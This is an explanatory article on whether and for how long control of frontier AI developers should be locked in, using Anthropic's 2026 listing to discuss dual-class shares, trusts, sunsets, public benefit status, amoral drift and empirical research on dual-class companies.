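# Should control of frontier AI developers be locked in, and for how long?

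## What does it mean to lock in control of a company?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Its initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) was the largest in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the time the sale closed a day later, investors had paid about $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, each with one vote (Anthropic, 2026). One special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Another lets a trust choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic warned investors that holders of the shares on sale "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which shareholders vote, as quoted in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share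 structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Anthropic is a frontier AI developer, one of the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its stated safety mission is to put safe and broadly beneficial AI ahead of profit where the two conflict. People who defend governance structures like Anthropic's argue that investors with the power to replace the board could also abandon the mission. Critics worry that when investors lack this power, nobody can remove the people in charge if they turn out badly.

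Control, in this debate, means the power to elect and remove most of a company's directors, or to decide most shareholder votes. Lock-in is any arrangement that keeps control with a named holder whatever the other shareholders want. The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) use nearly the same test in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, where a shareholder has a "lock on control" if they have more than 50% of the voting power or majority control of the board.

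### Who controls an ordinary company

Anthropic, like most of America's largest companies, is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware's rules, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and supervise the executives, and the executives run the business. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires the board to manage the company or direct those who do. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes this as the central mandate of Delaware corporate law. A shareholder with a million shares therefore cannot order the company to delay a product or cancel a contract. Shareholders who dislike what the company is doing can sell their shares or try to replace the directors.

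The Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provides for a yearly meeting at which shareholders elect directors, and any shareholder can ask a court to order one if the board delays too long. Each share has one vote unless the company's charter (its founding legal document, formally the certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. By default, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so a director who runs unopposed, as most do, could win with a single vote, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook. Most large companies have replaced this default with some form of majority rule.

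Shareholders with a bare majority of the votes can normally fill every seat on the board, because they can outvote everyone else on each one. A charter can soften this with cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, but few companies use it. The same majority can usually remove directors between elections without giving a reason. Shareholders also vote on mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, dissolving the company and most changes to the charter, though the board normally has to propose these first.

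Controlling a company doesn't require special shares. Someone who buys 51% of an ordinary company controls it, and Bebchuk and Kastiel's discussion on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put the threshold for effective control at about 30%. The lower figure can be enough because not all shareholders vote. If the holders of only 60% of the shares vote, 30% is half of the votes cast. But such a shareholder has paid for control in proportion, bears a large part of the loss when the company does badly, and gives up control by selling the shares. Lock-in tools weaken or cut these links between control and ownership.

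### The tools

A company writes most of these tools into its charter, where the Delaware Code requires it to set out the powers of each class of share. Investors can read the terms before they buy, but they often need to do some arithmetic to see the consequences.

High-vote shares are the most familiar way to lock in control. Founders keep shares with, say, ten votes each and sell the public shares with one vote each. This is called a dual-class structure, even when there are more than two classes. It creates a gap, known as a wedge, between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the company's economic value. Lichtenberg, using data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported that 41% of all companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

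Some companies go further and sell shares with no vote. On the day its public offering closed, Anthropic also sold about 313 million non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, for roughly $26 billion. They paid $83 a share, the same price as the public.

A share can also carry a fixed percentage of the vote rather than a set number of votes. The charter defines the share's votes as whatever number makes up that percentage of the total. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which described its offering to investors, Anthropic set the percentage at 50.1% for the co-founders' share, which has no economic rights.

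A charter can also give one class of shares a special right to elect directors. That class may then choose most of the board even if it has no vote on the mergers those directors negotiate. Under Delaware law, only the holders of that class can remove its directors without cause. A charter may also give some directors more votes than others, so holding most of the seats does not always mean controlling the board.

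A golden share has little or no economic value but lets its holder veto listed decisions, such as a takeover or the sale of a particular business. Governments have often kept one when they privatized a state company. A golden share does not let its holder direct the company. If it covers only takeovers, for example, the holder cannot use it to stop a reckless product launch or dismiss the chief executive who ordered it.

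Under foundation ownership, a non-profit foundation with a purpose set out in its charter controls the business, usually by holding a majority of the votes. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is a well-known example. A foundation has no shareholders of its own who could vote out its board or press it to sell, so the lock-in can last as long as the foundation does. Much depends on who appoints the foundation's board and whether any court or regulator will hold it to its purpose.

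A staggered board only slows a change of control. A Delaware company may divide its directors into up to three groups and elect one group each year. On a nine-member board with three groups, a buyer with every ordinary vote wins three seats at the first annual meeting and must wait until the second to reach a majority of six. The buyer cannot dismiss the other directors in the meantime, because shareholders may remove members of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause.

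A sunset is a charter rule that ends special voting rights. The simplest kind, a time-based sunset, turns high-vote shares into ordinary shares on a set date, perhaps ten years after the company goes public, even if no one has done anything wrong. An event-based sunset takes effect when a specified event happens. Winden (2018) classified the sunsets of dual-class companies in the *Columbia Business Law Review* and listed several triggers: the founder's death or incapacity, a transfer of the shares to someone else, the sale of much of the founder's stake, and dilution, where the high-vote shares shrink to a small part of the company.

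### How little equity a majority takes

Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founders hold 20 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds 80, with one vote each. The founders control 200 of the 280 votes, or 71.4%, while owning 20% of the equity. The gap between these percentages, called the wedge, is 51.4 percentage points.

For any founder stake *e*, written as a fraction of the equity, the founders' share of the votes is

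10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*)

Suppose one group owns a fraction *e* of a company's equity in ten-vote shares, and everyone else owns one-vote shares. The group has a majority of the votes when 10*e* is greater than 1 − *e*, which means *e* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. With *k* votes per share, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1), so for twenty-vote shares it is about 4.8%.

Below that line the founders lose their majority, and a growing company moves them toward it when it sells new shares to raise money. If the new shares carry one vote each and the founders buy none, the founders' votes stay at 200 while the total rises. The table compares the founders' shares with a single share that the charter gives a fixed 50.1% of the vote.

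| Total shares | Founders' equity | Founders' votes, at ten per share | Votes of a share fixed at 50.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0% | 71.4% | 50.1% |
| 150 | 13.3% | 60.6% | 50.1% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| 220 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 300 | 6.7% | 41.7% | 50.1% |

The founders with ten-vote shares can let the company more than double its share count before they lose control. The fixed share keeps its majority however many shares the company sells to raise money, because its votes grow with everyone else's. To hold 50.1% of the total, it must carry 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, votes for every vote that the other shares carry. If the others have 80 votes, it has about 80.3, and if they have 8,000, it has about 8,032.

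Founders can also lose control by selling their own shares, because high-vote shares usually become ordinary shares when sold to an outsider. In the 100-share company, founders who sell 10 of their 20 shares keep 52.6% of the votes, but selling one more leaves them with 49.7%. Holders of a share that carries a fixed percentage of the votes and no economic rights can sell every other share they own and keep the majority, unless the charter has a sunset that prevents this.

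Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated from the 2016 disclosures of Facebook, now Meta, that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had to keep at least 12.8% of the equity to hold a majority of the votes. The simple formula gives a lower threshold, 9.1%, because it assumes that one party owns all the ten-vote shares. If other people hold ten-vote shares amounting to a fraction *h* of the equity, and vote against the founder, the threshold rises to (1 + 9*h*)/11, which is 12.8% when *h* is about 4.5%.

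In 2016 Facebook adopted a plan to issue a new class of non-voting shares, which Zuckerberg's own votes approved. He could then have sold non-voting shares and kept his voting ones, which would have cut the minimum stake he needed for control to about 4.3%. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017 while facing a shareholder lawsuit. Non-voting shares also protect founders' control when a company raises money. If the 100-share company issued 400 of them, its founders' equity would fall to 4%, but they would keep 71.4% of the votes.

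So the ten-to-one ratio that investors see first is a poor guide to how large the gap between a controller's votes and ownership can become. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that more than 80% of the controllers of dual-class companies could reduce their stake below 10% and still have a lock on control. Their most striking case is Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Its two co-founders each owned about 18% when it went public in 2017, and could have reduced their stakes to 1.4% each without losing control.

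### Two labels that are not locks

Anthropic's filing describes the company as both a public benefit corporation and a "controlled company", but neither term settles who is in charge.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's filing gives its purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of the mission, but does much less to make them do so. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors meet their duty to balance these interests if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this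 duty, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, that was about 24,100 shares. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation still elect its board in the usual way. Unless another mechanism prevents it, they can choose directors who care little about the company's public benefit purpose, and can vote with the board to remove that purpose from the charter.

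Under Nasdaq's rules, a company is a "controlled company" when one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. It may skip some governance rules, including the requirements that most directors be independent and that independent directors oversee executive pay and board nominations, but it must still have an independent audit committee. The status depends on existing control and removes some of the checks that outside investors would otherwise have.

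### Three separate questions

Arguments about lock-in tend to conflate three questions: who should hold control, over which decisions, and until when. Someone might trust a panel of trustees with no money at stake and distrust founders with billions, or might think that trustees who lose nothing if they choose badly will decide carelessly. Choosing who holds control doesn't settle how much power they should have. A veto over a sale of the company gives far less power than the right to choose its directors, and a holder who deserves the veto may not deserve the right to choose directors.

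The last question often gets the least attention when a company goes public, because the founders are present, usually popular, and in a strong position to set terms. It is also hard to reopen later, since changing the charter generally requires the consent of the people whose power is at issue. Anthropic's two special shares differ on this point. According to Lichtenberg, the co-founders' share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

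## Why might a safety mission need protection from investors?

Founders who sell most of a company while keeping most of the votes owe buyers an explanation. At Anthropic the explanation is safety, and the case for it comes down to five statements:

1. Safety work costs a developer money and time.
2. Much of the benefit goes to people who own no part of the company.
3. Someone who buys the company, or gathers enough votes to choose its board, can therefore profit by cutting that work.
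4. Competitors, courts and the other shareholders will not reliably prevent this.
5. Whoever holds control instead will take better care of the mission.

Anyone who accepts all five claims should want to keep control away from investors. Scholars have written a good deal about whether investors would cut safety work and what might stop them, but less about whether the people shielded from investors would do any better.

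### Who pays and who benefits

A developer that holds a model back for two more months of testing loses two months of sales, and the chips running the tests cannot serve customers in the meantime. Rivals may use the delay to catch up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from Anthropic's prospectus that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models speed up the development of their successors.

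Some of the benefit of safety work comes back to the company, since customers pay for models they can rely on. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company's founders believe safety and commercial success go together. Investors will happily fund safety work that pays for itself, so the argument for protecting the mission from them concerns the work that never does.

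The case for protecting a safety mission from investors is clearest for the largest harms. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so a disaster that costs the world a hundred times the company's value hurts their stake no more than an ordinary bankruptcy would. Anthropic warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company wrote far less about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to warn people who buy shares, and those people also get votes, while everyone else gets neither the warning nor a vote.

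### Amoral drift

Investors would threaten a safety mission much less if they were decent people who voted accordingly. But in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) showed how a company owned by decent people can still lose its scruples, a process they call amoral drift.

Their example is a company that can operate cleanly, with a profit of $100 and no harm to anyone, or dirtily, with a profit of $150 and $60 of pollution that falls on outsiders. Society does better with the clean option, which is worth $100 against $90. Each shareholder gives the harm some weight λ, between 0 (only money matters) and 1 (a dollar of harm to strangers counts as much as a dollar of profit). A shareholder votes for the clean option when

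100 > 150 − 60λ, which means λ > 5/6.

Suppose most shareholders pass that test and the board plans to keep the company clean, so the whole company is worth $100. The takeover then works as follows, with $120 and $110 as example prices.

1. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy every share at a price that values the company at $120, whether or not a majority accepts.
2. The bidder announces that, after winning a majority, they will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at $110.
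3. Each small shareholder knows that their own choice will almost certainly not decide the outcome, and so feels hardly any responsibility for it. If the bid fails, they have sold at $120 and can buy back at $100. If it succeeds, $120 is better than $110. Selling wins either way.
4. Everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid. The new owner turns dirty and gains $30.

A board that expects this has a reason to make the company dirty first. Buying a dirty company to clean it up would lose money, because the buyer would have to pay at least $150 for something worth $100 once clean. Each well-meaning investor would therefore prefer that someone else take the loss.

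Hart and Zingales thought this exact takeover could no longer happen in America. Delaware's courts have made the low second price very hard to use. Most boards can also adopt a poison pill, a defence that makes an unwelcome purchase ruinously expensive, which in practice forces the bidder to win a shareholder vote. Activist hedge funds need other shareholders' votes too. When shareholders vote, each has to imagine casting the deciding ballot, so they take the harm into account again. The remaining drift comes largely from boards and fund managers who believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximize the share price.

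The remedy they favour is to let shareholders vote on the broad lines of company policy. People who cite amoral drift in support of founder control tend not to mention this. In the model, shareholders vote against the dirty option if the weight they give to strangers' welfare (λ) is greater than the extra profit divided by the harm. If the dirty option earned an extra $50 and did $1,000 of harm instead of $60, anyone with a weight above 5% would vote against it. For the same extra profit, the greater the harm, the less shareholders need to care about strangers to vote against it, which is an argument for trusting them with decisions about catastrophe.

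In the model, shareholders all agree on the size of the harm, but people's estimates of the danger from advanced AI differ enormously. An investor who thinks the danger is negligible can vote for the dirty option with a clear conscience. Shareholders also rarely get to vote on something like a testing budget. They vote on directors, each of whom supports a whole set of policies.

### Drift without shareholders

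*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies were private then, so they had no scattered public shareholders for a bidder to exploit. The chapter attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders," meaning employees and suppliers who own large stakes in a company and provide work or equipment it cannot do without.

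OpenAI's staff held shares at prices that valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024, and they could easily find other jobs. Microsoft was an investor and supplied the computing power, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would in effect paralyze its work. The non-profit board had no shareholders to answer to, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, it had to take him back within days. The chapter describes its account of those events as partly speculation, but whether or not that account is right, a special voting share does not stop engineers from leaving.

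The chapter's remedies have practical problems. A developer could tie the number of shares it awards staff to its safety record, but somebody would have to measure that record, and such awards usually run for three years, while the harm might take decades to appear. It could also issue bonds that cost it more if it abandons the mission, but only a limited pool of investors would buy them. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so it now has dispersed shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's model as well as the powerful employees and suppliers the chapter describes.

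### A vision that investors cannot yet judge

Another defence of founder control doesn't assume that profit and conscience conflict. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) start from the fact that business ideas take years to carry out. They define an "idiosyncratic vision" as a plan that an entrepreneur sincerely believes will beat the market's return, but whose merits outsiders may be unable to observe or verify. When early results are poor, investors can't tell whether the cause is a lazy founder, a temporary setback or bad luck. Even investors with the same information as the founder may disagree about the plan. If they have the votes, they may close the business or replace the founder just before the plan would have worked.

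Henry Ford's first car company failed after investors pressed for immediate production and Ford insisted on perfecting the design. Investors also controlled his second company, and they replaced him with Henry Leland. Ford kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani offer the case as evidence of how much entrepreneurs value control, but they don't claim that entrepreneurs are always right. They note that Leland's company, renamed Cadillac, successfully built the car that Ford had designed.

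An AI developer could make the same case for safety. It might expect careful testing to win customers in the long run, perhaps after an accident at a rival, while investors see only slower releases. But the founder in Goshen and Hamdani's theory is trying to make all shareholders richer in proportion to their holdings. The theory doesn't apply to a founder who expects safety to reduce returns permanently. That founder has to rely on the argument about outsiders and tell investors that they may end up poorer.

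Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge a drawback of their theory, which is that control that protects a good plan from investors also protects a bad one. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns of founders who pursue a costly and fanciful vision and expose the company to excessive risk. In the cases Goshen and Hamdani like best, the controller owns a large part of the company and so loses money when it does badly. A share with 50.1% of the votes and no economic rights does not create that restraint by itself, although its holders may own other shares. The case for protecting control also weakens with time, since investors learn more about a founder's plan each year.

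### Why a public-benefit purpose may not hold

Founders might hope to avoid the fight over control by writing the mission into the charter, as a public benefit corporation does. Directors of such a company can weigh the public's interest against a high takeover offer. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the benefit with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, the price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders.

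Directors can also weigh the mission and still take the money. Almost any informed and disinterested decision satisfies Delaware's balancing duty. The Delaware Code's public-benefit provisions give directors no duty to the people the company's stated purpose is meant to help, or to those its conduct harms. A town harmed by a reckless product launch might have other legal claims, but it could not sue the directors for failing to balance its interests.

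Directors who get the balance wrong also face little personal risk. A Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages for bad faith or disloyalty, but this failure counts as neither unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock does not on its own create a conflict, so a director with a fortune in shares may decide how much profit the company should give up for the public. The board also chooses the objectives and standards for the report it makes every two years, and need not publish it or have it certified by an outsider unless the charter or bylaws require this.

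Many investment funds own enough stock to sue over how a board balances profit against safety, but few have a motive, because a shareholder who sues for more safety is usually asking a court to reduce their own returns. Hart and Zingales doubted in 2017 that a duty to balance profit against a mission would constrain boards in practice, since courts already defer to boards on ordinary business decisions and a broad mission is harder to measure than profit.

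Investors with enough votes can also join the board in dropping the company's public benefit purpose. Under Delaware law, this now takes a majority of the outstanding votes, the same as other charter changes, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the co-founders' share protects the purpose because outside investors cannot assemble that majority while the share carries 50.1% of the votes.

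Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, or give them a reason to balance interests well. Anthropic created its trust to provide both the accountability and the incentive.

### Would investors really choose the danger?

A diversified investor has a financial reason to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion in a stock market worth $60 trillion. Skipping a safety measure would add $100 billion to the developer's value but create a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster that destroys 40% of the whole market. The expected loss is $24 trillion divided by 200, or $120 billion. An index fund that owns the same share of every company should therefore vote against skipping the measure, but an investor whose entire wealth is in the developer should vote to skip it, because they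 would share in the $100 billion gain and risk only their stake in the developer.

This is a problem for defenders of founder control, because founders typically have most of their money in one company. On this arithmetic, they are more tempted than the index funds they want protection from. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News, which should weaken the temptation. The company went further with its trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to its *Form S-1* (2026).

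That result depends heavily on the assumed chance of disaster, though. If the chance is halved to one in 400, the expected loss falls to $60 billion, and the same index fund should favour skipping the measure. The fund's calculation also leaves out harm to people who own no shares. Its managers may judge each company separately, especially if they think their legal duty is to raise the value of each one. A bidder or hedge fund, unlike an index fund, doesn't hold shares across the whole market. Hedge fund managers also take a share of the profits they make for clients, which *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* identifies as a strong incentive to take high risks. The objection gives a decent reason to trust broad index funds with some votes, but much less reason to leave a developer open to a single determined buyer.

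### Investors without votes still have money

A developer can take away investors' votes and still need their money. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By October, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it had raised a total of $141 billion, had $131 billion on hand, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Even if all of the roughly $120 billion from its November share sales had gone to the company, its cash would cover less than a third of those promises.

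Revenue has to cover the rest. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which is under $2 billion in adjusted operating profit. If sales stop growing quickly, the company will have to cut its commitments or raise more money from investors. They cannot replace the board, but they can refuse to invest, offer a lower price or ask for new terms.

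The need for capital can change a company's structure without any shareholder vote, as it did at OpenAI. The company once capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment and advised them to think of the money as something like a donation. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that OpenAI later justified moving away from that model by arguing that donations and capped profits could not meet the cost of building advanced AI.

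Earlier founder-controlled technology companies faced less pressure from investors. According to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), they had less need to raise new money that would dilute the founder, and their public offerings were commonly a way for venture capital investors to cash out. A frontier AI developer may have to repeatedly persuade investors to fund it.

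Dependence on investors also has limits. A company with $131 billion in the bank can ignore unhappy investors for quite a while, so raising money early offers some protection. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Buyers nonetheless made the offering the largest ever, on terms that gave them almost no say. Investors provide capital without conditions while a company is doing well. They can set terms when sales disappoint and rivals pull ahead, which is also when expensive safety work is hardest to defend.

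### Protecting people or protecting a mission

All of these tools give power to particular people. When Google went public in 2004, its founders kept control through dual-class shares, and its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". The motto was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, though ordinary investors never had the votes to force the founders to do so.

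In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development under certain conditions. It replaced the promise with goals it described as nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and some outside review. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical newsletter post, points out that the company raised $30 billion in the same month, though the timing does not prove that the money was the reason. Anthropic was still private, so no hostile bidder could have forced the change.

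A board sincerely committed to safety could also decide not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone, on the view that it would do no good unless the whole industry joined. Hart and Zingales described the same dilemma with two competing companies. If one company becomes clean and loses the market to a dirty rival, the rival may do more damage than the first company would have done. They left open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a board had reached its decision through this reasoning or had given in to its investors.

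A mission's wording can also change. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who examined copies of its charter documents. Its purpose is now the long-term benefit of humanity. The difference may be small, but it shows that people in control can edit the text meant to bind them.

Founders can try to choose successors who think as they do. Hart and Zingales observed that this mostly works in charitable foundations, though the Ford Foundation's later boards betrayed its founder's wishes. Foundations mainly decide where money should go, so shared values matter more than skill. A business depends more on competence, and a board that nobody can remove may keep bad managers for years. Directors of a frontier AI developer need both shared values and competence, because someone can believe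 in the mission and still be a poor judge of whether a model is safe to release.

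## What does the record of dual-class companies show?

Some American companies have long had boards that outsiders cannot remove. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, identified 1,151 listed companies that had dual-class shares at some point between 1971 and 2022, excluding banks, utilities and very small companies. Economists have compared such companies with ordinary ones on many measures, including share price, executive pay and acquisitions. Nearly all of them ask whether shareholders did well, which is a narrower question than whether anyone kept a promise to the public. Their work is still the best evidence available on how people behave when nobody can vote them out.

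### From family firms to software

American companies have issued shares without votes since at least 1898, when the International Silver Company authorized some. Critics attacked the practice so strongly that by 1926 the New York Stock Exchange refused to list non-voting common stock. Dual-class shares came back in the 1980s, when listed companies that feared hostile takeovers split their ordinary shares into two classes. Since 1994 the exchanges have shared a rule that lets companies go public with several classes of shares but bars listed companies from reducing their existing shareholders' votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) recounts this history in a survey of the research. Because of the 1994 rule, a founder who wants to lock in control usually has to do so by the day the company lists.

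The kind of company that uses these shares has changed too. In the late 1990s the best predictor of a dual-class structure was a person's name in the company's name, and the next best was being in the media business. Technology companies were no more likely than others to choose it until about 2015, and *Determinants of dual-class initial public offerings* (Fiesenig and Schirra, 2025) also dates a structural shift to the years after 2014. The 41% figure for 2025 represents 37 of the 90 offerings counted in *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026). Among technology companies it was 15 of 31. Adams and Ferreira exclude some structures adopted for tax reasons and get about 35%. By market value, though, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the technology offerings of 2025.

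The older studies below cover many family-run media businesses, so their results may not apply to a company that trains AI models.

### Why founders now win these terms

Investors generally dislike having no vote, and they used to get one more often. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs*, by Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues, examines what changed. An early version covered 5,760 offerings from 1994 to 2019, 614 of them dual-class, according to a summary on Free Writings (2021). The study grouped dual-class companies by who controlled them, such as founders, parent companies, private-equity funds or families. Founder-controlled dual-class companies grew from 3% of all offerings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019, while the other types stayed about as common as before.

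Their explanation is bargaining power. A founder who can raise plenty of money privately doesn't need the stock market yet, and can hold out for more votes. When private funds had more uninvested money for an industry, its founders were more likely to keep control and had a wider gap between their share of the votes and their share of the equity. The same money did not predict control by parent companies or private-equity funds. After cloud computing arrived in 2006 and cut the cost of building a software business, software companies became much more likely to go public under a founder's control. Founders with more bargaining power also accepted fewer sunsets.

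If this is right, a lock on control mostly reflects who had leverage on the day of the offering, and is little evidence of whether investors thought it wise. Anthropic, which had raised more than $100 billion before it listed, is consistent with this. But Adams and Ferreira point out that founders with leverage could have demanded a higher price for their shares instead. The data do not show whether they preferred votes for the perks or because they believed in their plans.

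### Votes and ownership

In *Extreme Governance*, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled the first full list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. These companies let them study votes and ownership separately, which is not possible in ordinary companies, where the two come in equal amounts. On average, insiders (officers and directors) in their sample had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights (the claim on the company's profits and value).

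Like most researchers on dual-class companies, Gompers and colleagues used Tobin's q, the market value of a company divided by the value of its assets, usually as recorded in its accounts. A q of 3 means that investors value the company at three times its assets. The researchers found that q was higher where insiders owned more of the company and lower where insiders had more of the votes.

When the researchers corrected for the fact that companies choose their own share structure, the link between votes and value mostly lost statistical significance, while the link between ownership and value generally remained. Adams and Ferreira consider the correction weak, so neither result proves cause and effect. But the ownership result was the only one that was consistent across every method in the study, and it suggests that the problem with many controllers is less how many votes they have than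 how little of the company they own.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about small-minority controllers explains why that would be so. Suppose the founder of a $10 billion company owns 5% of it in twenty-vote shares, just enough for a majority of the votes. An acquisition would reduce the company's value by $200 million but bring the founder $15 million worth of extra pay, influence and prestige. The founder's share of the loss is $10 million, so the deal leaves the founder $5 million better off and the other shareholders, who cannot stop it, $190 million worse off. A founder with 40% would lose $80 million for the same $15 million and would reject the deal.

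In general, a controller who owns a fraction *s* of the company gains from a bad decision whenever the private benefit *B* is greater than *s* times the company's loss *L*:

*B* > *sL*

The largest loss the controller would accept is therefore *B*/*s*. For the same $15 million benefit, a founder with 40% of the equity would accept a loss of up to $37.5 million, one with 5% up to $300 million, and one with 2% up to $750 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that 21.3% of the dual-class companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large and mid-sized American companies and some smaller ones, had a controller with less than 15% of the equity.

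### What happens to the money

If the argument is right, companies with a wider gap between votes and ownership will spend money worse. Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, tested this on the companies in the Gompers list, looking at four kinds of decision. They measured the gap as the ratio of insiders' percentage of the votes to their percentage of the cash-flow rights. In their largest sample, insiders averaged 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash-flow rights, and the average ratio was 2.2. The table shows what happened when the ratio rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies.

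| Decision | Sample, 1995–2003 | Change as the ratio rose |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cash | 503 companies | An extra dollar of cash added 8 cents less to shareholders' wealth |
| Paying the chief executive | 150 companies | About $1.05 million more a year |
| Buying other companies | 410 acquisitions by 189 companies | The buyer's share price reacted about 1 percentage point worse |
| Large increases in capital spending | 427 companies | An extra dollar of spending added 27 cents less to shareholders' wealth |

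The pay result is large, given that the average chief executive in the sample received about $3.5 million. A company can still withdraw from an acquisition after its share price falls on the news. Among the quarter of deals that the market received worst, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% at companies with a low ratio and 0.6% at companies with a high ratio, where controllers had thin stakes. All four effects were stronger where insiders held at least half of the votes.

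The average acquisition in the sample still raised the buyer's share price by about 1.4%, so these companies were not being looted. Adams and Ferreira object that the pattern might come entirely from low ownership, because the ratio rises both when insiders gain votes and when they own less. Masulis and colleagues compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, used each company's earliest ratio instead of later ones, and controlled for the quality of management. The pattern held each time, though they acknowledge that something they did not measure could still explain it.

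### Young companies and old ones

In a 2017 article, Bebchuk and Kastiel argued that dual-class shares get worse with age. They reasoned that a founder's special insight is most valuable early on, and that founders tend to sell shares over time, which makes it more tempting to benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, tested this on 695 companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019.

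A plain comparison made the dual-class companies look worse than others in every year. But they were also larger, older and in different industries. The researchers therefore paired each one, where they could, with a single-class company from the same industry that went public within two years of it, had between half and twice its assets, and had the most similar profitability. That gave them 563 pairs, and the picture changed:

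- At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average q of 3.20 against 2.81 for their partners, a premium of about 14%.
- The premium lasted for about six years, shrinking as it went.
- From about the seventh year the dual-class companies sold at a discount, which settled at roughly 0.2 of q.

The seventh year is a soft number. In two of the three extra checks the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

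Young founders accounted for most of the early premium. Dual-class companies whose founder still held a top job and was 49 or younger had a q about 0.57 higher over the first six years. Older founders, and founders of single-class companies, brought no reliable premium. The later fall coincided with a widening gap between insiders' votes and their ownership. Their average stake dropped from 44% to 35% within about four years, and the gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points within eight. By the seventh and eighth years, dual-class companies whose gap had grown had lost about 0.5 of q relative to single-class companies. Other dual-class companies had lost about 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance.

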